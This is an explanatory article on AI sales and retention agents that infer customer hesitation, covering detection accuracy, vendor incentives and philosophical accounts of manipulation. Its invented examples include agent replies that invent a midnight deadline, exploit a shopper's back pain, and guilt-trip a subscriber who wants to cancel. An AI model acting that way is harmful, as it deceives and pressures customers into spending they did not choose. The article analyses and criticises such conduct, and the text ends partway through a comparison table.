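# AI sales and service agents that exploit a customer's hesitation

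## What is at issue when an AI agent notices a customer hesitating?

An AI sales or service agent talks with customers by chat or phone on a company's behalf and can act on their orders and accounts. For example, it can recommend a mattress, take the order, change the delivery date and process the refund if the buyer returns the mattress. Human agents do the same work in shops and call centres. Personal shopping agents, which act for the buyer, are a separate product and still at an early stage.

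Customers often talk to these agents before they have made up their minds. They may ask about the warranty twice, remark that something is a bit expensive, or write that they are thinking of leaving. An agent can estimate from a customer's words, voice or behaviour that they are undecided. This estimate is inferred hesitation. The agent can then find out what the customer is unsure about and help with it, or use the uncertainty to hurry them towards the answer the company wants. Companies are entitled to sell, and good salespeople have always noticed doubt, but it is hard to say when an agent has gone from answering a doubt to exploiting it.

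AI sales and service agents are already a large business. Sierra, one supplier, has more than $400 million in annual recurring revenue and hundreds of customers, including JPMorganChase, Wells Fargo and Singtel, according to its founders' announcement, *Series F (Building the digital front door)* (2026). Much of the agents' work does not involve persuasion. Sierra charges for results such as a resolved problem or a paid insurance claim, but also for "a subscriber saved". The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), observed in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that most companies still limit their agents to narrow tasks and often hand customers over to a person.

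### Who is involved

The developer trains the underlying language model. The vendor builds an agent from one or more models and sells it. The deployer is the company that uses the agent with its own customers, and the customer is the person typing or speaking to the agent.

SiriusXM, the US satellite radio company, is the deployer of an agent called Harmony, and Sierra is the vendor. Harmony manages subscriptions, recommends programmes and, according to Sierra, can reset the satellite signal to a listener's car radio. Sierra's *Constellation of models* describes agents that use 15 or more models, some from outside developers and some Sierra's own, with fast models for looking up an order and others for reading long policy documents. The deployer supplies the policies, the limits and the tone of voice. Salesforce's *Supported Models* lists versions of Claude, which Anthropic develops and Amazon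 hosts, so a shop that buys its agent from Salesforce may rely on three other companies for each reply.

The model's developer, the agent's vendor and the business that deploys it all influence what happens when a customer hesitates. The developer's training affects how readily the model pushes. The vendor tunes the agent based on its results, and the deployer decides which discounts the agent may offer and what counts as success. The vendor's revenue may also depend on the customer's answer. Sierra's *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* lists a saved cancellation, an online purchase and an upsell (a customer's move to a more expensive product) among the results that can trigger a fee, and in most cases Sierra charges nothing for a conversation that ends unresolved. Sierra calls these incentives aligned, which is true for the vendor and the deployer, but the customer is not a party to their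 contract.

In the UK, at least, the CMA's guidance for businesses, *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), holds a company responsible for its AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if someone else designed the agent.

### Buying and cancelling

AI sales agents talk to customers who do not yet have the product. The consultancy BCG openly describes these agents as designed to nudge a user into becoming a paying customer. Companies that use them usually judge them by conversion, the share of visitors or conversations that end in a purchase, a booking or a qualified sales lead.

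*Selling in the Wild* (2026) is a study of a sales agent called Javo, which behaved much the same way as human sales staff. In conversations in which shoppers engaged, Javo asked about their needs before recommending anything 82% of the time (81% for the humans). It tied the recommendation to a stated need in 78% (72%), resolved an objection in 60% (57%) and proposed a concrete next step in 88% (78%). The median conversation was eight messages long for Javo and nine for the humans. The large difference was in cost, at six cents a conversation for Javo and $3.40 for the humans. At six cents, a company can afford to have a sales agent speak to almost everyone who pauses over a product.

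The "objection" in those figures is a customer's stated reason for not buying, and objection handling is the sales practice of answering it. Salespeople call whatever actually holds the customer back a blocker, and it may differ from the stated reason. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026), a test of how well language models sell, lists five kinds of objection: price, risk, trust, fit and timing. Under its standard, an objection is resolved only if the salesperson answers with specific, relevant evidence and the customer's later messages show that the worry has shrunk. A pressure tactic is an attempt to get a decision without giving a relevant reason for it, for instance by inventing a deadline or making the customer feel guilty.

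The same test also scores whether a conversation ends with a definite next step that the customer has accepted, with a vague "I'll think about it" as its example of an ending that falls short. This is a reasonable way to measure selling, but the salesperson loses points when a customer sensibly goes away to think.

In a retention conversation, the customer already pays, and the company tries to keep them when they ask to cancel or seem likely to. It usually makes a save offer, which is a discount, a pause or a different plan. Companies usually measure success by the save rate, the share of customers who set out to cancel but are still subscribed when the conversation ends. A customer who is delighted with a half-price plan and one who gives up on cancelling in irritation count equally as successes.

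The US Federal Trade Commission once proposed a wider definition of a "save", covering any extra offer, change to the agreement or reason to stay that a seller presents when a consumer tries to cancel (Federal Register, 2024). An argument with no discount attached would have counted. The Commission did not adopt its proposed limits on saves, but the definition remains useful because much of a retention conversation consists of reasons and appeals.

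An AI agent can also try to retain customers before they mention cancelling. Sierra's *Lasting relationships* describes "wobble moments", when a customer wonders whether a better option exists elsewhere. It gives the example of an insurer whose agent spots people leaning towards cancelling and makes them a personal offer before they have decided.

A company loses the sale if a shopper cannot decide whether to buy, so it has to do something to change that, but it collects another month's revenue if a subscriber cannot decide whether to cancel. A shopper can refuse a mattress by closing the chat window, while a subscriber who does the same goes on paying.

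### How a conversation differs from a web page

Online sales pressure is much older than AI agents. One form is the dark pattern, a design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make, often about their money or data. In Stanford HAI's *Can't Unsubscribe?* (2021), the privacy researcher Jennifer King gave familiar examples: subscriptions that are easy to start and very hard to cancel, notices that 25 people are looking at the same item, and countdown timers that restart whenever the shopper reloads the page. Over a decade, King had watched such designs move from the fringe of online business to ordinary clothing shops.

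The designer of a page of this kind has to guess which message will work, and every visitor who gets that version sees the same message, whether they are worried about the price or about their back. Companies do improve their pages by A/B testing, showing different versions to different visitors and keeping the one that sells best. King described firms testing thousands of versions this way, and feared that software tuned for clicks would arrive at coercive designs on its own, because they work. But companies learn this way from visitors as a group, and each visitor still sees a fixed page.

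An agent can change its approach after each reply. Suppose a shopper says a mattress costs too much, and the agent offers monthly payments. The shopper says the payments are fine but they want to ask their partner. The agent might then offer to send a summary the two can read together, or ask whether the partner really needs to be involved. The agent learns from each answer what has failed and what might work next. If it also remembers earlier conversations, as SiriusXM intends Harmony to do, it can use what it learned the next time they talk.

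Agents are useful mostly because they can notice a customer's hesitation and respond to it. A product page can't tell someone with a bad back whether a mattress is too soft for them, and a help page that lists six subscription plans is less helpful than an agent that asks what the customer watches. The CMA's *Agentic AI and consumers* sees real benefits for people who lack the time or confidence to deal with complicated markets. It also warns that agents which adapt to the individual and aim at conversion may manipulate more, and that customers may find the steering harder to see. The paper predicts these risks but does not measure them. Steering may be harder to see in a chat because customers see only their own conversation and have nothing to compare it with, whereas anyone can reload a web page and catch a fake timer starting again.

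### Two examples

Both of the following cases are invented.

A shopper is chatting with an online mattress shop's AI agent about a $900 mattress. They have mentioned that their back hurts in the mornings. The shop gives buyers 100 nights to return a mattress for a full refund, and it has no plans to change the price. The shopper writes, "I need to think about it."

The agent could address the doubt: "Of course, take your time. The price isn't about to change, and if you buy it, you have 100 nights to return it for a full refund. If you're unsure about something in particular, such as the firmness or the cost, I'm happy to go through it."

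Or the agent could exploit the hesitation by saying, "I understand, but I can only hold this price until midnight, and they're going fast. You told me you wake up in pain every day. How many more mornings like that do you want?"

In the second case, a subscriber pays $30 a month for a video streaming service and has watched nothing for six weeks. The service also has a $15 plan with adverts, and it lets people pause for three months without paying. The agent can cancel a subscription on the spot. The subscriber writes, "I think I want to cancel."

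An agent that addresses the doubt might say: "I can cancel that for you now, and you can still watch until the end of the month. If the cost is the problem, there's a $15 plan with adverts, or you could pause for three months and pay nothing. Would you like one of those, or shall I cancel?"

An agent that presses the subscriber might reply, "Oh no, we'd be so sorry to lose you! You've been with us for four years, and you'd be giving up your whole watchlist. Can you tell me what we did wrong, so I can fix it before you do something you might regret?" The subscriber now has to explain themselves, and ask again if they still want to cancel.

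Real replies are rarely this tidy. Sometimes a sale does end at midnight, and some subscribers would want to know about the watchlist.

Sierra's *How Casper turns a big purchase into a lifelong relationship with AI* describes a close business counterpart to the mattress case, the mattress company Casper's agent Luna 2.0. It calls a mattress a significant purchase that needs careful thought, and contrasts the "pressure-free experience" Casper hopes to offer with the hard selling of traditional mattress shops. It also reports that many customers feel more at ease discussing their sleep with the agent than with a salesperson. If so, shoppers may tell an agent things they would not tell a salesperson, and the agent can use a remark about back pain to recommend the right mattress or to sharpen its sales pitch.

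### What the company and the customer want

A company can have good reason to respond when a customer hesitates. A shopper who says "I need to think about it" may not have seen the return policy, and may go without a mattress they would have liked because nobody mentioned it. A subscriber who means to leave over $30 a month may be glad to stay for $15. The technology trade association CCIA (2023), objecting to the Federal Trade Commission's proposal, described saves as efforts to educate consumers about reduced or revised offers before they cancel. An offer the customer has never heard of is information that some people can use, though "educate" is a generous word for a sales pitch. A company also doesn't have to be neutral about its own product. It may make its best case and ask a customer to think again. Sierra promises that its agents will do this with "No hurry or hard sells".

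The customer's interest is harder to read from a chat. Some hesitant people do want an answer or a lower price. Others made up their minds several messages ago, and "I need to think about it" is a common polite way to say no. A person may be tired, embarrassed that they can't afford $900, or unsure how to refuse a helpful agent. "I think I want to cancel" can express real doubt or be a softer way to say "cancel it". King pointed out that dark patterns work best on people who struggle with crowded web pages, including older people with little online experience and people not reading in their first language. They may find a conversation easier to follow than a web page, but they may also find it harder to end.

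## How does an agent infer hesitation, and how often is it wrong?

An agent often has to judge from only a few words whether a customer is hesitating and why, and it usually has to reply within seconds.

### From a message to a label

Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, set out one scheme for the first part of this. Chen had 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, most of them parents looking for a partner for an adult child. Of these customers, 793 paid. A second language model took a customer's message, along with the conversation up to that point, and gave it three labels:

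- a stage, which is exploring, engaging, considering, deciding or resisting
- an emotion, which is positive, neutral, hesitant or negative
- a blocker, which is price, trust, capability, timing, outside circumstances, an earlier failure or none.

The model also picked out the few words that had settled the matter.

If a mattress shopper writes, "I need to think about it," the words fit three readings. A model using this scheme might return "considering", "hesitant" and "none", since the shopper has given no reason. It might instead give "price" as the blocker because the mattress costs $900, or treat the sentence as a polite no and return "resisting".

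The agent then has to choose a reply based on the label. It might mention monthly payments if the blocker is price, or the 100-night return policy if the blocker is trust. If the stage is "resisting", it might say goodbye or try harder to make the sale. The customer's next message produces a new label, and the process repeats.

Chen used the labels to study finished conversations, mainly to compare real customers with simulated ones, and not to steer the agent. CSI, the agent in *Towards Personalized Conversational Sales Agents* (2025), builds a profile of the customer during the chat and uses it to choose its next action. It recommended and persuaded more successfully as a result, although its customers were language models.

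A single label is weak evidence about what a customer will do. Chen's detailed figures come from 1,109 messages in 374 of the conversations. The model labelled 25.1% of the messages from people who never paid as "resisting", and 16.0% of the messages from people who did. Across the whole collection, 28% of customers paid. If the same rates hold there, a "resisting" label lowers the estimated chance that a customer will pay from 28% to about 20%.

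The label also varies with what the agent has just done. In a subset of 595 messages, real customers resisted 10.6% of the time after a neutral question, 18.9% after a push to close the sale and 40.3% after reassurance. Reassurance probably doesn't cause all of that resistance, since agents tend to reassure people who are already doubtful. The figures therefore can't show which moves cause resistance.

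Chen has not yet checked the labels against human readers. Repeating part of the analysis with a model from a different developer gave the same main result, which is somewhat reassuring, but two models can misread a customer in the same way. For example, Chen notes that a model may read a curt message as resistant when the customer just types that way.

### Words that can mean no, later or make me an offer

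Researchers were trying to detect resistance before today's language models existed. *RESPER* (Dutt, Sinha and colleagues, 2021) sorted the ways people resist persuasion into seven types, including "hesitance". It used 530 conversations in which one person tried to get another to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children, and 800 simulated haggling conversations between a buyer and a seller.

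Hesitance meant different things in the donation and haggling conversations. People who hesitated to donate said they were unsure or would give later, for instance because they had to wait for a cheque. Hagglers who hesitated were keeping the conversation going so that the other side could make a better offer. An agent that improves its offer whenever someone hesitates would therefore interpret hagglers correctly but pester potential donors.

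Questions were also ambiguous. In the charity conversations, people who asked more factual questions, such as where the money went, were more likely to refuse to donate. Dutt and colleagues suggest that some were stalling and others were looking for a reason to say no. Similarly, a shopper who asks about the warranty twice may be about to buy or may be looking for a reason not to.

Their detector had a macro-F1 score of 0.56 on the charity conversations and 0.66 on the haggling, where a perfect score is 1. Macro-F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms, and gives each category equal weight. Most of the detector's mistakes were failures to notice resistance at all. The model was small by present standards. Current ones would probably do better, but they won't remove all the ambiguity, because it is in the conversations themselves.

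Indirect refusals are especially easy to misread. Customers in Chen's paper wrote replies such as "busy", "no need" and "headache". Chen describes the first two as culturally specific forms of polite resistance, in a setting where people avoid a blunt no so that nobody loses face. Elsewhere, a customer who writes "busy" may mean only that they are busy now and would be happy to hear from the company the next day.

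The labelling model marked those three replies as "resisting". But it labelled another customer's "Thanks teacher" as "considering", although Chen reads it as a polite way of ending the conversation. If Chen is right, an agent that trusted the label would have kept selling to someone who was trying to leave.

Chen studied one service in one language, so we don't know how often a detector would misread "busy" from a German or Brazilian customer. An agent can at least ask whether the customer would like to talk another time or would rather not continue.

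Customers are the best judges of their own willingness. In *User Willingness-aware Sales Talk Dataset*, Hentona, Baba and colleagues (2024) had five experienced salespeople chat by text about wireless earphones with 109 people in Japan, who believed they were talking to an automated system. Afterwards, the customers rated how each of the seller's messages had affected their willingness to keep talking, to give information and to buy.

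Customers said that 54% of the messages made them more willing to keep talking, but that far fewer made them more willing to buy. So an agent shouldn't assume that a friendly, talkative customer is close to buying. Whether customers ended up keener on the earphones had almost no connection with the messages they liked, but it was connected with the messages that put them off. Successful conversations had only a third to a half as many off-putting messages as the others.

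Hentona and colleagues then trained an older model, GPT-3.5, on the conversations, and 48 people talked to several versions of it. The version trained only on the successful conversations made people more eager to buy in 23% of its chats. Adding the customers' ratings raised this to 33%. The figure was 44% for a version that focused first on keeping the customer talking, then on getting information, and finally on the sale.

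This is evidence that knowing how willing a customer is helps an agent sell, but not that the system could detect that willingness. The last version started trying to close the sale at the seventh turn, whatever the customer had said. Nobody spent any money, because the earphones were fictional.

GPT-4o, a stronger model, did best, at 58%, with no special training and no labels. An agent can evidently be persuasive without writing down any estimate of the customer's state, which leaves an auditor no label to inspect.

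### Hesitation in the voice

Phone agents can also draw on the customer's voice. *Audio-Text Cross-Attention with Psycholinguistic Support Features for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition* (Martins, Pisaia and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual signs of doubt in speech: a longer delay before answering, more pauses, slower and quieter speech, and a pitch that varies more and rises at the end. It adds verbal hedges such as "I think" and words of contrast such as "but".

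Martins and colleagues also separate ambivalence from indifference. Suppose one subscriber has strong reasons both to stay and to leave, say 4 points on each side, and another hardly cares, with half a point on each. Subtracting one side from the other gives zero for both subscribers. Taking the smaller number gives 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second, so the system includes that measure. The first subscriber might be glad to hear about a cheaper plan, while the second may not want to discuss it.

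Most recent measurements use a collection of 1,427 videos in which 300 people in Canada answered questions designed to bring out feelings such as willingness, resistance and doubt. Gu, Luo and Guo (2026), in *Multimodal Ambivalence and Hesitancy Recognition with Bidirectional Audio–Text Cross-Attention*, trained a detector on the voices and transcripts and tested it on 525 videos. It was right 72% of the time, whereas calling everybody hesitant would have been right 61% of the time. The detector found 258 of the 318 hesitant videos, but it also flagged 86 (42%) of the 207 in which the speaker was not hesitant.

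Other systems do somewhat better. Martins and colleagues came third in a 2026 competition on the same collection with a macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.70 for Gu and colleagues on the public test videos. *CF-Net* (2026) reports 0.736 in that competition. It gives 0.727 as the best published score in the previous competition, which used different test videos, so systems seem to be improving, but slowly.

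Voice may add less than one would expect. In *HSEmotion Team at the 11th ABAW Challenge* (2026), a detector that used only the transcript scored 0.734, while the full system, which also used sound and video, scored 0.731. That is encouraging for text agents, but the speakers' answers in these videos averaged about 130 words, while Chen's customers sometimes replied with a single word.

People disagree about who is hesitating, which also limits how well anyone can measure these systems. *BAH Dataset for Ambivalence/Hesitancy Recognition in Videos for Digital Behavioural Change* (2025) reports that, in a small sample, agreement between trained annotators was 0.65 on whole videos and 0.41 on single frames, where 1 is perfect agreement.

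Systems can score much higher when hesitation is defined more narrowly. *ArguScale* (2026) describes a system that helps teachers follow several student discussions at once. It counts a speaker as hesitant after two or more disfluencies in a turn, such as an "um", a drawn-out sound or a pause of at least a second. The system caught 98% of the utterances that human annotators had marked as hesitant, and 80% of those it flagged were correct. The annotators were listening for the same ums and pauses, so these scores show that the system can detect halting speech, but not whether it can tell that a speaker is undecided.

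The system raised false alarms for less fluent English speakers because they paused and used fillers throughout. A separate detector for uncertainty, based on rising pitch, misjudged people who habitually end their sentences on a high note. If a company used such a system on its cancellation line, it could classify a customer speaking their second language as persuadable even if they had firmly decided to leave.

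General emotion detectors have a related weakness. *EmoNet-Voice* (2025) compared audio models with expert listeners and found that the models did well on animated states such as teasing but struggled with quiet ones such as contemplation. A customer who is thinking over an offer is closer to the quiet states.

There is little field evidence, and what exists is unfavourable. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) reports interviews with call-centre staff whose software displayed alerts about customers' emotions. One said the software relied on volume and often misclassified normal loudness as a bad attitude. Most of the staff ignored the alerts because they could hear how the customer felt. When an AI agent handles a call alone, no person is listening who could notice such errors. Some laws also restrict emotion recognition, regardless of its accuracy.

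### Using the signal to stop

A seller who can tell that a customer is unlikely to buy can also leave them alone. *Learning When to Quit in Sales Conversations* (Manzoor, Ascarza and Netzer, 2025) studied this in 11,627 calls from a large European telecoms company. The company's 79 salespeople phoned mobile customers and asked them, in Spanish, to switch electricity supplier. Only 5.5% of the calls ended in a sale, and the unsuccessful calls took up 82% of the salespeople's time on the phone.

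The researchers first trained GPT-4.1 to predict from a call's first 60 seconds whether it would fail. Given a random failed call and a random successful one, the model would rate the failed call as riskier 94% of the time. When they ranked the test calls by predicted risk, every call in the riskiest 60% had failed, and salespeople had spent 55 hours on those calls.

A prediction alone doesn't settle when to hang up. Another half minute costs time, but it may also reveal something. Manzoor and colleagues therefore treated the choice as an optimal stopping problem, in which someone must decide at each moment whether to wait or quit. The aim is to maximise

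J = E[ w(1) + w(2) + … + w(τ − 1) + q(τ) ]

Here τ is the moment of quitting, w(t) is the reward for waiting through period t, q(τ) is the reward at the end, and E means the average over calls. Waiting has a negative reward, because it uses up time. The final reward is 1 if the call runs its course and ends in a sale, and 0 otherwise. The best value the seller can still get from a conversation s at time t is then

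V(t, s) = max{ q(t), w(t) + E[V(t + 1, s′)] }

where s′ is the conversation one period later. The first term is the value of quitting now and the second is the value of carrying on. Since quitting early earns nothing, the rule is to carry on only while the expected return is worth more than the time.

Manzoor and colleagues valued a salesperson's time by the sales it could produce. An average call lasts 195 seconds and has a 5.5% chance of success, so 30 seconds is worth 0.055 × 30/195, or about 0.0085 of a sale.

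Solving the equation directly would require forecasting everything the two people might say next. The researchers instead identified the best decision for each call in hindsight, which was to quit at the first opportunity if the call failed and to stay if it succeeded. They trained GPT-4.1 to imitate those decisions from the transcript so far. The resulting system follows the call and advises the salesperson to wait or quit, but never talks to the customer.

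They tested it on 2,438 other calls, which included 132 sales. When it could quit at 60 or 90 seconds, it cut total call time by 36%. The paper's introduction says it kept 130 of the 132 sales, but the results section says 128, which fits the paper's other figures.

A more aggressive version, which could also quit at 30 seconds, cut call time by 54%. The detailed results show that it kept 110 sales and would have hung up on one buyer in six, yet the paper's abstract combines the 54% figure with the claim of "preserving nearly all sales".

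Results were weaker in a campaign six months later, aimed at customers of a cheaper brand. Of 405 sales, the cautious version kept 328 and the aggressive one 275. Manzoor and colleagues still estimate that the company would benefit, by 10% and 16% respectively, because its staff could use the time saved to call other people. That is a sound argument for the company, but the aggressive version misjudged about a third of the customers who went on to buy. All these results come from recorded calls, not live use, and OpenAI gave the researchers financial support.

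The human salespeople made the opposite mistake of quitting too rarely. They ended only 11% of calls at around the 60-second mark, while the cautious version of the model ended 75%. They gave up mainly when they heard "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested"). The words in that phrase were far more closely linked to their decisions to quit than to the predicted risk of failure. Customers said it in the first minute of only 7.4% of the failed calls, so waiting for an explicit no was a poor strategy in these Spanish-language calls.

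The model relied on a wider range of phrases, which changed as the call went on. At 30 seconds, it tended to quit after "dígame" ("tell me") or "quién" ("who"), when the salesperson might not have reached the right person yet. By 60 seconds, it relied on signs of disinterest, and by 90 seconds, on reasons for it, such as a sentence with "tengo" ("I have") from someone who already had a supplier.

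Manzoor and colleagues conclude that salespeople give "no me interesa" ("I'm not interested") too much weight. That seems right for predicting sales, but a customer who says it is also asking the salesperson to stop, which is a better reason to stop than a low chance of a sale.

AI agents won't necessarily quit early as this system did. The model saved time for human salespeople, who could talk to only one person at a time. An agent like Javo costs a few cents a conversation and can hold many at once. Continuing a conversation therefore costs almost nothing, so an agent using the same formula would carry on with almost anyone who has any chance of buying. The formula doesn't include the customer's time. A deployer could change that by adding a penalty for every extra minute the agent spends on someone who seems to want to leave.

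### How many people would a detector misjudge?

These invented numbers illustrate how such error rates affect a cancellation line. Suppose 1,000 people open a cancellation chat, of whom 300 would stay for a discount and 700 just want to leave. A detector flags 80% of the first group and 25% of the second as persuadable.

| | Flagged as persuadable | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want a discount | 240 | 60 | 300 |
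| Want to leave | 175 | 525 | 700 |
| Total | 415 | 585 | 1,000 |

Of the 415 people the agent now tries to keep, 175 (42%) wanted to leave. The detector is wrong about only a quarter of the leavers, but there are so many more of them than people who want a discount that this produces a lot of mistakes. If only 100 of the 1,000 wanted a discount, the same detector would flag 80 of them and 225 of the others, so 74% of the people it flagged would have wanted to leave.

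The 25% may also be too low. Gu and colleagues' detector caught 81% of hesitant speakers and wrongly flagged 42% of the rest. It had a different task, but with those rates and the original 300 and 700, 54% of the people it flagged would have wanted to leave.

An agent can also repeat the judgement after every message. If it checks three times and acts on any positive result, it will flag 58% of the leavers at least once, assuming the errors are independent. In practice, errors about the same person tend to be correlated, so the true figure would be lower, though still above 25%.

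A vendor could truthfully advertise the detector in the table as 77% accurate, or as finding four out of five customers who can be saved, but a deployer couldn't work out from either claim how many of the flagged customers had already decided to leave. Sierra's description of an insurer's agent that spots people leaning towards cancelling has the same limitation, since it describes only what the agent is for. To judge how well the agent works, a deployer would need to know how often it flags people who have already made up their minds, and how common such people are.

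How much a mistake matters depends on what the agent does next. If it shows the discount once, next to a button that cancels the subscription, the 175 customers wrongly flagged as hesitant lose a few seconds. The company could then drop the detector and show the offer to all 1,000 customers, including the 60 hesitant ones the detector missed. If the agent instead keeps asking the 175 to reconsider, some of them will give up and go on paying. If the company judges its detector by who stayed, it will count those people as correct predictions.

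## What separates answering a doubt from exploiting it?

An agent that reads every hesitant customer correctly can still treat them badly. Philosophers and lawyers call this manipulation, but they disagree about what makes an influence manipulative, so they judge the same sales pitch differently. *The Ethics of Manipulation*, Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018, revised March 2026), surveys the main accounts. Some philosophers think manipulators bypass a person's reasoning, some that they trick the person, and others that they apply pressure that stops short of force.

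### Influence the customer cannot see

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision, because it is easiest to bypass people's reasoning when they don't notice. The paper contrasts this with a car dealership manager who wants the sales staff to work late in summer. The manager could argue that shoppers stay out later then, so the staff would earn more commission, and if that fails, could offer overtime pay. Both are persuasion, because the staff can see what the manager is doing and can still say no. Threatening to sack them would be coercion, because it leaves only one acceptable choice. They would still know exactly why they were working late, whereas people under a hidden influence don't know exactly why they are acting as they do.

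Susser and colleagues give an example in which friends parade fine martinis in front of a person who loves them but shouldn't drink. This is unkind, but Susser and colleagues don't count it as manipulation because the person can see the temptation and fight it. In another example, friends hear that someone plans to spend the evening drinking. Knowing that this person worries about gaining weight, they post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them, without saying why. That is manipulation, even if every article is accurate and staying sober is the better choice.

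Hidden influences usually exploit a weakness in how people make decisions, and Susser and colleagues worry more when someone targets a particular person's weakness. The invented midnight deadline in the mattress example is manipulation on this account, because the shopper knows that the agent wants a sale but doesn't know that the deadline is false.

Plenty of manipulation is obvious to the person being manipulated, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the examples of nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips. A subscriber who reads "we'd be so sorry to lose you" knows what the company wants. Susser and colleagues reply that people who can see the pressure still make their own decision. In their view, pressure that people can't resist is coercion, and people who could have resisted but gave in acted on a bad reason.

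Susser and colleagues apply the same reasoning to Uber. When drivers tried to log off, Uber sent them messages such as one saying they were $10 away from making $330. The drivers may have felt pushed, but the push was neither hidden nor much tailored to them. Susser and colleagues would worry if Uber secretly matched the earnings target to a driver's unpaid bills.

This reply keeps the definition consistent, but the subscriber pays the same $30 whether the guilt trip was hidden or obvious. The variation with the unpaid bills is more useful because it is close to what an agent can do. A subscriber can see that the agent is appealing to guilt, but not that it chose guilt because of something they wrote two messages earlier.

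Susser and colleagues think manipulation is harmful mainly because it undermines autonomy, people's ability to act for reasons of their own. *Autonomy and online manipulation*, which takes their article as its main example, objects that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous. Experiments, rather than the definition of manipulation, would then have to settle whether online manipulation undermines autonomy.

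### Influence that leads the customer astray

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) argues that a manipulator tries to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they ought to be, whether or not the attempt is secret. On this account, beliefs should be true, and people should attend to all the facts that bear on their decision and no others. They should most want to do what they think they have most reason to do. Their emotions should fit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

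A charity appeal that contains only true statements can still be manipulative if it fails to mention that a very high share of the money goes on overheads. In Noggle's example of misplaced emotion, a couple, Jack and Jill, are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is worried about layoffs at work, and Jack brings them up to make her anxious enough to give in. Her worry may be reasonable, but it has nothing to do with which family they should visit.

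The shopper's bad back is harder to classify, because it is a good reason to care about mattresses. But the shopper has only asked for time to think, and one more night on the old mattress makes little difference. When the agent asks, "How many more mornings like that do you want?", it gives the pain more weight than it deserves in the decision whether to wait. The agent also assumes that a new mattress would cure the pain.

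Pressure fits this scheme less well than trickery does. Nagging may create no false belief or misplaced emotion, as the encyclopedia points out, yet most people would call it manipulative. In his later "Mistake Account" (2025), Noggle answers that people who give in to pressure make a different mistake, because they act against their own better judgement. This fits a subscriber who has firmly decided to leave but types "fine, I'll stay" after the fourth appeal. But another subscriber might reasonably decide that ending the conversation is worth $30, and it is hard to say what mistake that person has made. The encyclopedia leaves open whether the new account will convince people.

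Noggle also judges an influence by what the influencer believes. On his account, an advertiser who sincerely thinks a product will do what the advertisement suggests isn't manipulating anyone, just as a person who believes the earth is flat isn't lying when they say so. When Gillian Brock suggested the sincere advertiser as a counterexample, Noggle accepted the result but added that such advertising might still be wrong for other reasons. This answer is tolerable for human advertisers but awkward for AI agents, which may have no sincere beliefs about the products they sell.

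### A company that can study every customer

Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argues that digital commerce lets a company look systematically for each customer's weak moments, because it combines a good salesperson's ability to guess from a customer's watch what they can afford with an advertising network's ability to reach millions of people at once. In one of Calo's examples, a firm raises the price of flowers because it knows the buyer has just fought with their spouse. On this view, almost anyone may be vulnerable for a short time, for example when a trusted source tells them after a long day at work that something is about to run out.

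Calo accepts that personalisation alone is harmless, and often helpful, as when a website adapts to a visitor's poor eyesight. It becomes a warning sign when the company's interests diverge from the customer's. The company then profits from the gap between what customers would do in their own interest and what they do when pushed. Sceptics say that sellers have always done this, and that every seller would like more money than the buyer wants to pay. Calo admits that there will be borderline cases, but courts already have to decide when influence is "undue" or a contract term "unconscionable".

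Other sceptics ask what harm it does. Calo answers that customers pay more, buy things they don't need, or spend time and money avoiding the tricks. Vladeck (2014), in *Digital Marketing, Consumer Protection, and the First Amendment*, found most of this persuasive, but thought some factors might reduce the risks and that regulators could already deal with some of the worst abuses.

Calo compares such companies with estate agents who are supposed to help a buyer but earn a larger commission if the buyer pays more. Vendors such as Sierra, which can charge a fee for each cancellation their AI agents prevent, are in a similar position. But the comparison only helps identify which AI agents to watch. An AI agent with this incentive may mention a $15 plan to keep the customer, and the customer may still be glad to hear about it.

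### Silence can fail a customer too

None of these accounts implies that an agent should keep quiet when a customer hesitates. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whose work the encyclopedia discusses, treats manipulativeness as an excess whose opposite fault is holding back advice that might help. Without such advice, a shopper may miss the return policy, and a subscriber who cancels for the summer may lose a watchlist that a free pause would have saved. Calo notes that companies have powerful incentives to help and please their customers, as well as to exploit them.

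An agent may also appeal to emotion. On Noggle's account, it isn't manipulative to describe starving children vividly so that a listener gives their suffering the weight it deserves. Similarly, an agent could properly remind a shopper who is about to choose a mattress for its looks to consider their back.

It can also be condescending to assume that people who buy after a sales pitch must have been tricked. Someone who buys a $900 mattress at five to midnight may just want the mattress. Sarah Skwire made this complaint about *Phishing for Phools*, by the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller. She suggested that they called certain sales practices manipulative because they themselves thought the customers' choices irrational.

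Having to put something first doesn't entitle an agent to put first whatever sells, though defenders of persuasion could argue that it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers a similar argument about nudges, which are subtle influences meant to improve people's choices, with the example of a man on a crowded subway car. He is bound to bump into people, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes.

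### Five tests and two conversations

A company may not need philosophers to agree on a definition before it checks its agent. Anne Barnhill, another philosopher in the encyclopedia's survey, argues that for many practical purposes it matters more to identify the specific feature that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. The accounts above suggest five questions about an agent's reply.

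- **Does it address the blocker?** Noggle's norms require attention to what bears on the decision, and the customer's actual reason for hesitating usually does.
- **Is it true and complete?** The charity appeal shows why truth alone isn't enough.
- **Would it still work if the customer knew why the agent said it?** A hidden influence tends to fail once the customer sees it.
- **Would the agent also say what favours not buying?** This is the information that a company with diverging interests has most reason to leave out.
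- **Does a clear refusal end the attempt?** Even honest and relevant arguments can be too much for someone who has asked not to hear them.

The last question also covers conduct that may not be manipulation. According to the encyclopedia, a person who keeps offering rational arguments after the listener has made clear that the arguments are unwelcome probably isn't manipulating the listener. Noggle likewise says that a sincere adviser can be pushy or fail to respect someone's right to reject advice.

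The table applies the questions to the four replies in the mattress and subscription examples. None of the customers has refused outright, so the last row shows only whether the reply leaves them an easy way to refuse.

| | Mattress, helpful | Mattress, pressing | Subscription, helpful | Subscription, pressing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
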